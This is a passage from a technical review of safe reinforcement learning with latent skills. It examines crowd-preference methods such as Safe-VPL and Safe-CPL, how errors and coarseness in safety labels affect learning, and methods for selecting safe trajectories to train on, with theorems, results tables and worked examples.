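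The experiments don't meet this condition. Lin and Brown set K to 10 because larger penalties hampered exploration when they trained the agents that produced the recordings. In their Run environment, the task reward is at most 1 per step and the simulated users compare segments of 64 steps, so the theorem would need K above 128. With K = 10, the users strongly prefer safety, but they can still prefer a segment with up to six unsafe steps to a safe one if it serves their goal much better.

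Theorem 4.3 is the discouraging result. The learned ranking matches the ranking of one group exactly if that group's share of the data exceeds

(|T| − 1) / (N_min + |T|)

Here |T| is the number of trajectories, N is the number of trajectories the group ranks between a given pair, and N_min is the smallest N among the pairs on which users disagree. Any group that disagrees with this one must disagree about at least one pair of trajectories that are adjacent in this one's ranking, so N_min is always 0 and the threshold is 99% for 100 trajectories. A dominant group can take over with a much smaller share than that. A tighter bound in the appendix implies that a simple majority is enough when the other groups rank everything in exactly the opposite order.

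For example, suppose 90% of the data comes from users who like slow driving and 10% from users who like fast driving, and nobody likes driving through a wall. There are three trajectories, and a new task rewards speed.

| Trajectory | Borda count, 90:10 split | Borda count, 50:50 split | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and safe | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Fast and safe | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Fast, through the wall | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |

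If the learned reward equalled the Borda count, the agent would choose the fast, safe trajectory only when the weight ω was between about 0.35 and 0.75. It would drive through the wall if ω were smaller and drive slowly if ω were larger. With evenly split data, any ω from about 0.29 up to 1 would work. If slow driving earned 0.7 on the new task instead of 0, no weight would work with the 90:10 split. A developer also has no safety signal on the new task to help find the right weight.

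Lin and Brown checked both predictions by training a reward on data in which one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the other. Safe samples received higher rewards than unsafe ones, but the reward also favoured the majority's goal.

### Inferring what a user wants

Their remedy is to learn a range of behaviours that different users would like, then choose among them based on the new task. The new task's reward then never has to be traded off against a learned one. Since the users' goals are hidden, the first step is to infer them.

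For this they use variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It adapts the variational autoencoder to choices:

1. The encoder reads a set of comparisons from one user and outputs a bell-curve distribution over a latent vector z.
2. The decoder is a reward function r(s, a, z), which predicts that user's choices through the Bradley–Terry model.
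3. Training rewards accurate predictions and applies the usual KL penalty to the encoder.

Two users with different goals should get different values of z, even if nobody states their goals. Poddar and colleagues used the method to personalise a system for each user. On one language dataset with two simulated users who disagreed about pets, their reward model predicted every choice, while a single shared reward model predicted 63%. On harder datasets built from ratings of chatbot answers, their model predicted 75% of choices and the shared model 50% with two kinds of user, and 61% and 53% with four.

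The encoder can fail by ignoring its input. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a test for this that reverses all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. If the model has failed, the two users get almost the same z. *VISTA* (2026) calls this collapse a known limitation of the method. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a different failure, in which the encoder returned invalid numbers in two simulated control environments. It also found that variational preference learning generalised worse to unseen users than the paper's own methods.

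Collapse would probably reduce the performance of safe skills more than their safety. If every user gets the same z, the model reduces to a single crowd reward, which by Theorem 4.2 still favours safe behaviour but captures only one preference about what to do.

### Two ways to turn choices into skills

Lin and Brown use a z with four components and train one policy network, π(a | s, z), whose behaviour for each value of z is a skill. Their first variant, Safe-VPL, applies offline reinforcement learning to the recordings, with r(s, a, z) as the reward for each z. It needs a large set of recorded trajectories in addition to the comparisons.

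The second variant, Safe-CPL, needs only the comparisons. It uses contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy on preferences without reinforcement learning (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023, *Contrastive Preference Learning*). Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge clips by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best available one, rather than by total reward. For instance, if the only reward is for reaching a goal, two clips that both stop short have the same total reward, but a clip heading away from the goal has higher regret than one heading towards it. Regret should also distinguish dangerous clips from safe ones, since a clip that ends just before an unavoidable collision contains no violation but has high regret.

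The mathematics relies on a standard result for policies that maximise reward plus randomness. For the best such policy π*, the advantage of an action (its regret with the sign reversed) is

A*(s, a) = α · log π*(a | s)

where α sets how much randomness counts. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages, and a segment τ gets the score f(τ | z) = Σ γᵗ · α · log π(aₜ | sₜ, z). Training maximises the predicted probability of each recorded choice:

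P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(f(τ₁ | z)) / (exp(f(τ₁ | z)) + exp(λ · f(τ₂ | z)))

Like SAFER's loss, this loss makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely, but its push weakens as the gap between them grows. With λ = 1, a preferred segment that already leads by 5 gets about 1/75 of the push it would get at a tie.

With λ = 1, only the difference between the two scores matters, so a policy that moves much of its probability to unrecorded actions can fit the choices just as well. A λ below 1 favours policies that keep the recorded actions likely, but it also weakens the pressure against bad segments. With λ = 0.5, which Lin and Brown used in four of their six environments, the loss pushes a rejected segment's score down only half as hard as it pushes the preferred segment's score up.

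Training the encoder and the policy together was unstable, so the encoder is first trained with a reward model, as in Safe-VPL. The reward model is then discarded, and the policy is trained alone with the encoder frozen.

### Choosing skills for a new task

On the downstream task the skills stay fixed, and the high-level policy can pick a new z at every step. Its only rewards are r_new and a bonus of β·log p(z), which favours values of z near the centre of the bell curve. An offline version needs no new experience because it learns from the old recordings, relabelled with r_new. It also has a term that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, and Lin and Brown tuned the weight of this term separately for each environment. Without a safety signal, a developer could tune that weight only by reward.

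Each component of z is also limited to between −3 and 3. This hardly restricts the policy, since about 99% of draws from a standard four-dimensional bell curve fall inside these limits. The bonus does more to keep z among the familiar skills, and in their tests a larger β gave safer but less capable behaviour.

### What the safety results assume

Corollary A.6 in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* says that any combination of the skills is safe if each skill is optimal for its own learned reward. The argument is short. Each learned reward ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones, so an optimal skill never commits a violation, and joining violation-free pieces gives a violation-free whole. It depends on several assumptions:

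- The data are unlimited, every user treats the same actions as unsafe, and K is large enough for Theorem 4.2.
- The encoder sorts users into a finite number of types, and the comparisons for each type include enough pairs of safe and unsafe trajectories.
- A safe continuation exists whenever a skill takes over. A skill that ends with a car a metre from a wall at full speed has committed no violation, but the next skill can't avoid one.

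The second assumption is the furthest from practice. The real encoder is continuous, so the high-level policy can choose a z between those of two kinds of user, where the model has never had to predict anyone's choices. The policy needs these in-between values to produce new behaviour, such as a speed between two users' favourites. But they can also produce unsafe behaviour, as in the earlier glass example, where the path between two safe behaviours runs through an unsafe one.

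Theorem A.7 tries to cover imperfect skills. If skill j falls short of its optimum by δⱼ, and the agent uses at most m skills in a trajectory, the claim is that

expected violations ≤ (1/K) · Σ δⱼ ≤ m · max δ / K

The proof takes the worst case to be one where the whole shortfall consists of penalties for violations, but a violation can also earn extra task reward. Suppose K = 100 and a dangerous shortcut incurs one penalty but earns 80 more task reward than the best safe route. The skill falls short by only 20, so the bound is 0.2 violations, although one occurs. At least in a deterministic environment, dividing by K − R instead of K repairs the bound, where R is the largest possible difference in task reward. In the example this gives 20/20 = 1. But the experiments use K = 10, which makes K − R negative in Run, so the corrected bound gives no guarantee there.

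The theorem also averages each shortfall over the skill's usual starting states, but when skills are combined, each one begins wherever the last one stopped. The result applies only to actions that are always forbidden. If safety means staying within a total budget, two skills that each stay within it can exceed it when the agent alternates between them.

Lin and Brown also analyse what happens when the encoder assigns users to the wrong type. If at most a share ε of the data assigned to a type belongs to other types, the learned ranking is still correct for any two trajectories more than |T|·ε/(1 − ε) places apart. With 100 trajectories and 10% wrong assignments, the two trajectories must be at least 12 places apart. These mistakes mainly reduce the variety of the skills, because all users are assumed to share the same safety penalty.

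### Results with simulated users

Lin and Brown computed every preference from goal rewards and a safety penalty they wrote themselves, rather than collecting any from people. For Safe-VPL they used the rewards directly, and for Safe-CPL they used advantages from an agent trained on the full reward, including the penalty. The agents that produced the recordings had learned each goal first without the penalty and then with it, so the data mixed unsafe and safe behaviour.

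The experiments used six environments. In Run, a ball moves between two lines that it must not cross. The simulated users preferred a speed of 0 or 5, and the new tasks required other speeds in that range. In Reach, the users wanted the ball at one of four corners, and the new tasks had targets elsewhere on a map with hazards. Circle was similar to Run, but with circular motion. In Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, simulated robots had to move in a given direction without breaking a speed limit. The new tasks for Ant and Swimmer covered 40 directions, of which the users had preferred four. HalfCheetah can only move forwards or backwards, and the users had preferred both, so it had no new goals.

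The comparisons included an agent trained on the task reward alone, an equal-weight sum of the task reward and the crowd reward (ω = 0.5), and a version of that sum with preferences based only on safety. The table shows average reward, then average safety cost, for the offline version. A reward of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches an existing method that had access to the true safety penalty. A cost of 1 matches the task-only agent.

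| Environment | Task reward only | Sum with crowd reward | Sum with safety-only preferences | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.04 / 1.000 | 0.83 / 0.101 | 0.98 / 0.024 | 0.98 / 0.166 | 0.98 / 0.069 |
| Run | 1.00 / 1.000 | 1.00 / 0.000 | 0.99 / 0.000 | 0.95 / 0.000 | 0.97 / 0.000 |
| Circle | 1.27 / 1.000 | 1.09 / 0.000 | 1.04 / 0.000 | 0.90 / 0.000 | 0.91 / 0.000 |
| Ant | 1.23 / 1.000 | 0.77 / 0.078 | 0.98 / 0.007 | 0.90 / 0.001 | 0.76 / 0.007 |
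| Swimmer | 2.39 / 1.000 | 0.83 / 0.000 | 1.34 / 0.014 | 0.88 / 0.001 | 0.99 / 0.005 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.85 / 1.000 | 0.44 / 0.107 | 0.93 / 0.014 | 0.96 / 0.004 | 0.92 / 0.018 |
| Average | 1.46 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.05 | 1.04 / 0.01 | 0.93 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 |

Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL both removed about 97% of the safety cost and kept more than 90% of the reward of the method that had access to the penalty. On HalfCheetah, the raw cost per episode was about 696 for the task-only agent, 2.7 for Safe-VPL and 12.3 for Safe-CPL. The weakest result was on Reach, where the hazards are placed at random in every episode and Safe-VPL still committed a sixth as many violations as the task-only agent. When the high-level policy could gather new experience, the average reward and cost were almost the same, at 0.95 / 0.02 and 0.93 / 0.02.

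The sum with safety-only preferences did at least as well on average, with a reward of 1.04 and a cost of 0.01. If people are willing to judge safety separately, adding a learned safety reward may be enough, and the skills are mainly useful when the same choices mix goals and safety. Even with mixed choices, the equal-weight sum earned more reward than either skill method on Run and Circle, with no violations.

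The raw results for that sum on Reach, Run, Circle and Swimmer are identical in the offline and online tables, down to the standard deviations, although the two settings use different training. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the figures for this baseline are less reliable than those for the others. All the results are averages over only three random seeds.

The method used 160,000 or 320,000 comparisons per environment, 80,000 from each simulated user. At ten seconds each, 160,000 comparisons would take one person about 440 hours. Using fewer comparisons hurt safety more than task performance.

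The number of choices per user also mattered. The encoder normally saw 16 choices from one user at a time. When Lin and Brown used smaller sets but kept the total number of choices the same, safety became much worse. They suggest that z then describes individual trajectories instead of users, so the less dangerous of two unsafe trajectories can count as a good example.

By default, every simulated user also judged the same pairs of segments, which a real crowd rarely would. When each user judged different pairs, average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03 for Safe-VPL and from 0.02 to 0.10 for Safe-CPL. The paper describes this as a slight loss of safety, but Safe-CPL's cost increased fivefold.

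### When one group supplies most of the choices

In the imbalanced tests, one user supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, or 91% of the data in environments with two users and 77% in those with four. The table again gives offline reward and cost, averaged over the six environments. The sum is also averaged over ten values of ω from 0.1 to 1.

| Method | Balanced | Ten to one |
|---|---|---|
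| Sum with crowd reward, average over ω | 1.07 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.04 |

Averaging over ω makes the sum look worse than it would with a good weight, because the average includes settings that nearly ignore safety and one that ignores the task. But nobody can choose a good weight without a safety signal, so the average is a rough guide to what a developer could expect.

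The results for individual tasks are more convincing. With ω = 0.1, the agent earned high rewards but was unsafe on many tasks. With ω = 0.9, it was safe on every task but did well only on those close to the majority's goal, as in the slow-driving example. The skill methods did well across the range of tasks, except that Safe-CPL's cost on HalfCheetah rose from 0.026 to 0.136.

These tests vary how much data each user supplies, but all the users agree about what is unsafe. Randomly flipping the choices raised the cost but left the reward largely unchanged. Real users may also disagree systematically, and Lin and Brown call it an open question whether a shared standard of safety would emerge from human choices.

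### One question about pets

Lin and Brown also ran a small test with text. It used one query, a request to talk about a kind of pet, and three categories of response, about birds, dogs and cats. Some responses had a harmful statement added, such as encouragement to abuse animals. The agent chose between two given responses and did not write any text itself.

Two simulated users produced the 5,000 training comparisons. The first, who made 80% of them, ranked the categories A > B > C, and the second, who made the other 20%, ranked them C > B > A. Both always preferred a safe response to a harmful one. The two new tasks rewarded responses according to the rankings B > A > C and C > A > B, whether or not the responses were harmful. Here each z selects a reward function instead of a policy, and the agent picks the response with the higher reward under that function.

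An agent trained on the task reward alone scored 0.95 on average and chose a harmful response 24% of the time. An agent trained on the sum with ω = 0.25 scored 0.94 and chose one 22% of the time. The skill method scored 0.75 and never chose a harmful response.

The score of 0.75 may be the highest that a perfectly safe agent could reach on this test. Half of the test pairs contained one harmful response. If that response belonged to the higher-ranked category in about half of those pairs, a perfectly safe agent had to give up the reward on about a quarter of the test.

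However, the setup made success fairly easy. The two users disagreed about every pair of categories, so for each pair, one of them already preferred the order the new task required. The high-level policy only had to choose which user to follow. If both users had preferred dogs to cats, the policy could not have put cats before dogs by following either of them.

The test shows that a preference against harmful text can be preserved in a latent space and carry over to new rankings, even when the new task rewards harmful choices. It is weak evidence about chatbots or agents that write their own text, because the harm was a plainly offensive addition to a harmless sentence and each decision was a single choice between two prepared answers. An agent that uses tools takes many steps, and an action that looks harmless can cause damage later.

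### Skills for language-model agents

Nobody seems to have published a larger test of a safety-shaped latent skill space on language-model agents. Existing work on latent skills for these agents mainly aims to improve performance. *CodeSkill* (2026) uses a variational autoencoder to learn skills for programming agents and measures how many software issues they resolve. *LatentSkill* (2026) converts written skills into changes to a model's weights. With Llama3-8B, this raised success on simulated household tasks by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with putting the written skills in the prompt.

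The closest work on safety is probably *SkillHarness* (2026), which is about agents that operate a computer. Its agents explore, then turn their successes and failures into a library of skills, each with learned limits on when it is safe to use. Because the skills are library entries rather than points in a latent space, people can presumably inspect the limits. But a planner still has to apply the limits correctly, whereas a frozen safe skill would act safely without that step.

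*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) gives a reason to build safety into the skills. In its experiments, language models controlled robots under a safety constraint stated in words. Adding a memory of task skills raised the success rate but did not make the robots safer, and made them less safe in some tests. The agents mostly respected the constraint when they had no stored skill for a movement and had to plan it from scratch. A stronger model did not help, and GPT-6 Astra with added skills was the least safe combination tested.

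## How good do the safety labels have to be?

In most of the experiments so far, a simulator or a formula supplied the safety labels, so they were complete and correct. People would label less of the data and make mistakes. Four properties of the labels affect what a skill learner can get from them:

- accuracy, meaning how many of the labels are correct
- granularity, meaning whether a label covers one step, a segment or a whole trajectory
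- quantity, meaning how much of the data has labels
- timing, meaning whether a label marks the harmful step or the earlier step that made the harm unavoidable.

### How errors spread between the two pools

As an invented example, suppose the recordings contain 1,000,000 steps, 10% of them unsafe, and 5% of the labels flip at random. The "safe" pool then holds 855,000 safe steps and 5,000 unsafe ones, so about 0.6% of it is unsafe. The "unsafe" pool holds 95,000 unsafe steps and 45,000 safe ones, so about 32% of it is safe. The errors hurt the unsafe pool more because there are nine times as many safe steps to mislabel. The imbalance gets worse when violations are rarer:

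| Steps that are unsafe | Labels flipped | Unsafe share of the "safe" pool | Safe share of the "unsafe" pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 84% |

A method that imitates only the safe pool trains on far fewer unsafe steps than the raw recordings contain, but 0.6% of its training steps are still unsafe. A policy that reproduced this rate independently at each step would commit at least one violation in about 44% of 100-step tasks.

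If a method pushes down the likelihood of every action marked unsafe, about a third of that push falls on safe actions. The harm depends on how strong the push is. Suppose the loss averages separately over the steps marked safe and the steps marked unsafe, then multiplies the unsafe average by λ, as SAFER's contrastive term does. In the 5% case, training still raises the likelihood of the average safe step unless λ is above about 3. SAFER's λ was at most 0.0001, so false alarms would do little damage.

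The 5,000 unsafe steps in the safe pool would be a bigger problem for SAFER. They raise the density of unsafe actions, and the 95,000 correctly labelled unsafe steps lower it by more only if λ is above about 0.009. At λ = 0.0001 the upward effect is about 86 times stronger, so a flexible decoder would learn the mislabelled actions almost as if it had no unsafe examples. With perfect labels nothing raises the density of unsafe actions, so even a tiny λ can have an effect.

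Random flips are probably a mild form of error. People are more likely to misjudge close calls, such as a gripper that passes a millimetre from the side of a box. If all 45,000 false alarms fell on 90,000 close passes, the push on those passes would outweigh the pull at any λ above 0.16, rather than only above 3. The robot would then lose the precise movements it needs for narrow containers.

It is hard to say how realistic a 5% error rate is. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) cites estimates that 20–40% of the preference pairs in language-model alignment datasets are noisy. But people can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better, and it is usually easier to judge whether a gripper touched a box.

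### Flipped preferences hurt safety more than reward

The only direct test of how label errors affect safe latent skills seems to be Lin and Brown's, in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. They flipped simulated users' choices at random with increasing probability. Safety got worse as the noise increased, while the task reward hardly changed. They show the results only in charts, without exact figures for each noise level.

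Lin and Brown suggest that the noise corrupts the safety signal but leaves the skills varied enough for the new task. The high-level policy also receives the new task's reward without errors, so it can still find the skills that earn that reward, but its information about safety comes only from the noisy labels.

Another reason comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a safe clip has 10 more units of utility than an unsafe one, and 1 more unit than another safe clip that suits the user's goal less well. With 5% of the choices flipped, a model fitted to each pair separately would estimate gaps of about 2.9 and 0.9. The safety gap shrinks from ten times the goal gap to about three times, so a small gain in progress toward the goal can more easily outweigh a safety violation. With unlimited data, the ranking stays correct at any flip rate below 50%, but the safety gap shrinks as the rate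 rises.

In Lin and Brown's appendix, Safe-CPL's average cost rose fivefold when each simulated user judged different pairs of clips. Most of the increase came from a few environments, including Reach, where the cost rose from 0.059 to 0.249, and Swimmer, where it rose from 0.008 to 0.120. When Safe-VPL had to learn its skills from the clips in the comparisons, without the extra recordings, its reward fell from 0.94 to 0.88 and its cost rose from 0.02 to 0.04. Training the skills for fewer steps slightly reduced the reward and left safety fairly stable.

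Wrong violation labels may not have the same effect as wrong labels in pairwise comparisons. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, whereas violation data can contain so few unsafe examples that false alarms outnumber them. Flipped violation labels would also discourage safe actions that the new task needs, which could reduce reward as well as safety. Nobody seems to have published a test that flips some of SAFER's labels and retrains it.

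### Marking the crash or the mistake

An accurate label can still fall on the wrong action. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If the driver starts braking 24 m from the wall, the car hits it two seconds later at 4 m/s. An accurate step label marks the crash step as unsafe, but the action at that step is full braking, the best one available. The mistake was failing to brake slightly earlier. At ten steps per second, that happened about 20 steps before the crash, at a step labelled safe.

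A method that makes actions marked unsafe less likely would learn from this recording to brake less near a wall. The problem is probably small in SAFER's experiments, because a slow robot arm can stop almost at once. It would be larger for cars, drones and walking robots.

LSPC's cost critic handles this in principle. Every action in the last two seconds leads to the crash, so the cost of full braking is no higher than usual for those states, and it gets a weight near 1. Delaying the braking gets a lower weight because braking earlier would have avoided the crash. Safe Skill Planning marks only the ten steps before a violation, which cover half of the braking, but its positive-unlabelled training doesn't treat the earlier steps as safe.

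### Labels for segments and whole trajectories

It is easier to say that something went wrong in a clip than to find the exact step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) uses the natural rule that a trajectory is unsafe if at least one segment in it is unsafe. If a learner then copies the label to every step, harmless steps get an unsafe label too. Suppose 1% of steps are harmful and they occur independently:

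| Each label covers | Data marked unsafe | Harmful share of the "unsafe" pool | Harmful share of the "safe" pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 steps | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 100 steps | 63% | 1.6% | 0% |

Coarse labels therefore act like errors in one direction, with safe actions labelled unsafe but not the reverse. The safe pool stays clean but loses data, and the unsafe pool becomes nearly useless as a list of actions to avoid. The effect is weaker in practice because violations tend to come in bursts.

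*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) takes this view explicitly. An evaluator watches a whole trajectory and judges it segment by segment, and the learning algorithm treats the problem as classification with noisy labels. To save effort, the algorithm also chooses which trajectories to show the evaluator based on their novelty.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, try to infer the safety of individual steps from approvals or rejections of whole trajectories. Their model reads a trajectory in order and gives each step a credit. The product of the credits so far is the predicted probability that the trajectory has not yet broken the constraint, so credits of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98 give a probability of about 0.49. A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the credits as its safety signal.

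The labels alone don't always show which step made a recording unsafe. For example, two steps with credits of 0.71 each give about the same product as steps with credits of 0.5 and 1. If every recording that contains late braking also contains a crash, the model can attribute the unsafe label to either one and fit the labels equally well. Separating the two requires recordings in which one occurs without the other. Low and Kumar describe the credits as useful substitutes for the true costs and don't claim to recover those costs. They report that the method satisfied unknown safety limits in continuous control tasks, but this doesn't establish that the credits fall on the right steps.

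Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, avoid assigning blame to single steps. Their method, PreSa, uses pairs of segments with two kinds of feedback: which segment earns more reward, and whether each one is safe. Each segment gets a score u, which is high if the policy has made its actions more likely than a reference policy does, compared with the average segment. The safety loss is

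λₛ·E[1 − sigmoid(u)] over safe segments + λᵤ·E[1 − sigmoid(−u)] over unsafe segments

The weights λₛ and λᵤ compensate for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe segments. PreSa uses this loss as a constraint while learning from the reward preferences.

This loss should handle wrong labels better than SAFER's. The push on a segment labelled unsafe is strongest at u = 0 and about 38 times weaker at u = −5, so it can't grow without limit. It is equally weak at u = 5, where the policy strongly favours the segment, so a wrong label there has little effect. But a correct label on a dangerous segment could also have little effect if that segment is very common in the recordings.

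PreSa is also one of the few methods here tested on both human feedback and synthetic labels. According to its abstract, it outperformed other methods, including some that had the true rewards and costs.

The same three researchers had earlier used labels for whole trajectories. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024) use a cost threshold and the total reward to sort trajectories into two sets. The desirable set contains safe trajectories with a high reward, and the undesirable set contains all the unsafe trajectories and the safe ones with a low reward. They train a classifier to tell the sets apart and use its scores to train a policy that produces desirable trajectories.

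This suits a single task but would be risky for reusable skills, because it treats safe behaviour that doesn't help with that task as something to avoid. If the old task rewarded fast driving, slow and careful driving would be grouped with the crashes, and the skill would be missing when a new task required it. A skill learner should probably split the recordings by safety alone.

### How far 200 labels can go

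Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, ask how few labels are enough to select safe training data. A trajectory counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model that scores states, using comparisons between short clips that say only which one is safer.
2. Score each recorded trajectory by the average score of its states.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random and label each one as over or within the budget.
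4. Test selections of the best-scoring trajectories, starting with the top 15% and widening to the top 70%. Continue as long as the labels support the claim that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe.
5. Train a policy to imitate the last selection that passed.

If the first test fails, the method issues no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead. The method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. This guarantee applies to the training data, not the policy.

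The first test is demanding because only about 30 of the 200 labels fall in the top 15%, and at most about four of those can be unsafe. A selection that is truly 10% unsafe passes about 82% of the time. One that is truly 20% unsafe meets the target but passes only about 26% of the time.

More labels help only if few enough of the best-scoring trajectories are unsafe. On the PointGoal1 navigation task, 200 labels gave a certificate in about 66% of attempts, and raising that to 90% would take at least 360 labels. On the Ant task, more than 25% of the best-scoring trajectories were unsafe. The method certified them in under 1% of attempts, but all of those certificates were wrong. A certificate is therefore much less convincing on a task where certificates are rare.

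Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, counting a policy as safe if its average cost stayed within the budget of 20 or 25:

| Method | Safety information | Safe tasks out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Safety Curation | clip comparisons and 200 yes/no labels | 12 |
| Classifier and imitation | 200 yes/no labels | 11 |
| BC-Safe | a yes/no label on every trajectory | 12 |
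| Segment version of BC-Safe | full labels, applied to segments | 2 |
| CDT | a cost for every step | 5 |
| CPQ | a cost for every step | 4 |
| Contrastive preference learning | the same clip comparisons | 4 |

Only four of the 12 safe results came with a certificate. The other eight used the cautious selection.

The comparisons improved safety only slightly. A classifier trained only on yes/no labels was safe on 11 to 13 tasks, using anywhere from 50 to 400 labels. Replacing the 200 yes/no labels with numeric costs for the same trajectories didn't help either. On this benchmark, choosing which whole trajectories to imitate seems to matter more than having detailed costs.

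The labels came from the benchmark's cost function, not from people. Haroon and Fleming report that label noise made the selection less precise but never led to a false certificate. This makes sense for random noise, because randomly flipping 5% of the 200 labels would make a selection that is 25% unsafe look 27.5% unsafe, which makes the test stricter. An evaluator who missed a fifth of the violations would be more dangerous, because a selection that is 30% unsafe would look 24% unsafe and the guarantee would no longer hold.

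### Why whole trajectories worked better than parts

The segment version of BC-Safe failed on 13 tasks despite having full labels. One possible reason, based on the car example, is that the seconds before a crash contain no violation. A filter on segments therefore keeps the approach to the wall and removes only the impact, while a filter on whole trajectories removes both.

Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting individual steps, with weights computed from either exact costs or exact future costs. Neither did better than their learned score on any of the nine tasks they analysed. On HalfCheetah and Ant, exact values led to costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. The learned score dropped as a violation approached, which gave it some of the timing information that exact step costs lack. But the exact future costs had that information too, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

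They argue that weighting breaks up safe behaviours that last many steps, and they prove it for a simple corridor where an agent takes either a safe or a risky action at each step. In one version, 20% of the recordings come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from an agent who acts safely 70% of the time, so 76% of the actions at each step are safe. If safe actions count 20 times as much as risky ones, the imitating policy acts safely 98.4% of the time. It then avoids risky actions for 100 steps about 21% of the time, and for 1,000 steps almost never. Imitating only the trajectories without violations gives a perfectly safe policy, whatever the length.

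The proof assumes that the policy samples actions in their weighted proportions and has no memory of its past actions. A policy that always took the most common action would be safe in this corridor without any labels. A decoder with some memory, like SAFER's, could in principle learn to continue behaving like the expert.

LSPC weights individual steps and stayed within its cost limits on all 28 of its tasks, which is another reason not to generalise too far. Its weights depend on the action as well as the state, and its policy uses only a small part of the latent space. Haroon and Fleming don't compare their method with LSPC, and the two groups use different budgets.

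### Is it enough to imitate only the safe recordings?

Removing unsafe trajectories helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a safe policy. BC-Safe trains on data with no unsafe trajectories, yet its policies exceeded the cost budget of 25 on three of the 15 tasks, including PointButton2 (average cost 32.9) and PointCircle2 (44.2). A trajectory with a cost of 24 counts as safe, so small imitation errors can push a policy over the budget.

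Swimmer shows more clearly that a policy can exceed its cost budget even when the selected data meets its safety target. The selection from Certified Safety Curation was 14.5% unsafe, well within the target, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. The results varied widely between the five training runs. A larger selection based on the same scores gave a cost of 15, so too little data may have been part of the problem.

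A policy that is acceptably safe on average can still exceed its budget in many episodes. Across all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming estimate that an episode has a 22% chance of exceeding its budget with their method, 24% with BC-Safe and 63% with a policy that imitates all the data.

The closest evidence on reusable skills comes from SAFER's experiments. PARROT, trained only on safe steps, committed nearly four times as many violations as SAFER. However, Slack and colleagues removed only the unsafe steps and kept the rest of each attempt, so PARROT may have learned the movements that led up to each collision.

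### What carries over to reusable skills

All the methods for coarse or scarce labels in this section train one policy for one task. Their ways of cleaning data could still help a skill learner, which can train on any selection of recordings. Haroon and Fleming tested something close to this by training CDT on their certified selections. CDT trained on the full data exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks. When trained on the certified selections, it was safe in all 36 runs across four tasks.

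The benefit depended on how many unsafe trajectories the selection contained. When up to 40% could be unsafe, simple imitation was still safe on 22 of 24 selections, but CDT exceeded the budget on at least one selection for every navigation task. Haroon and Fleming explain that imitation averages over the data, so the safe majority has more influence, while CDT targets high rewards and can favour the unsafe minority.

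A high-level policy that chooses skills to earn reward is more like CDT in this respect. Skill learning is also designed to preserve the variety in the recordings, so a selection that is 25% unsafe could give unsafe behaviour its own region of the latent space. The new task's reward could then lead the policy there. Reusable skills will probably need cleaner data than a policy that only imitates, but no experiment has measured how much cleaner.

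PreSa's loss might carry over more directly. Its labels cover segments, as do the skills in SPiRL and OPAL, so one label could apply to one skill if the lengths matched. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar use the loss to train a single policy, and it is not yet known whether it would also keep every skill a decoder can produce safe.

Researchers could answer part of the question by removing every attempt that contains a collision from SAFER's recordings and training PARROT on the rest. They could then compare this version's safety violations on new tasks with those of SAFER and the original PARROT. Repeating the comparison with 5% of the labels flipped would also test whether SAFER's unsafe examples still help when some are mislabelled.

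## What happens when the new task goes beyond the recorded experience?

Even perfect labels only describe what the recordings contain. A downstream task can go beyond them in three ways, each with its own kind of harm:

- **Missing behaviour.** The task needs a safe action that nobody recorded. Suppose every recorded gripper lifts objects straight up out of open boxes, and the new box has a lip over half the opening. The robot has to tilt the object to get it out, but none of its skills do this, so it fails.
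- **Unfamiliar state.** A skill that was safe in the recordings is unsafe in the new conditions. Suppose a car learned on dry roads to brake 30 m from an obstacle. At 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², it stops with 5 m to spare. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the same skill hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.
- **Unmarked hazard.** Nothing in the recordings or labels marks something as dangerous. Suppose the labels cover only contact with the box, and the new task has a glass vase beside it. A sideways swing of the arm counts as safe, so the agent may knock the vase over.

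Behaviour missing from the recordings is the easiest problem to notice because the agent earns no reward. A model of the recorded states might detect an unfamiliar state, though likelihoods are unreliable for this. An unmarked hazard can go unnoticed until someone sees the damage. It is worse if the recordings include arms knocking over vases and those steps are labelled safe, because SAFER would then make these movements more likely.

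### SAFER's six tasks were not new

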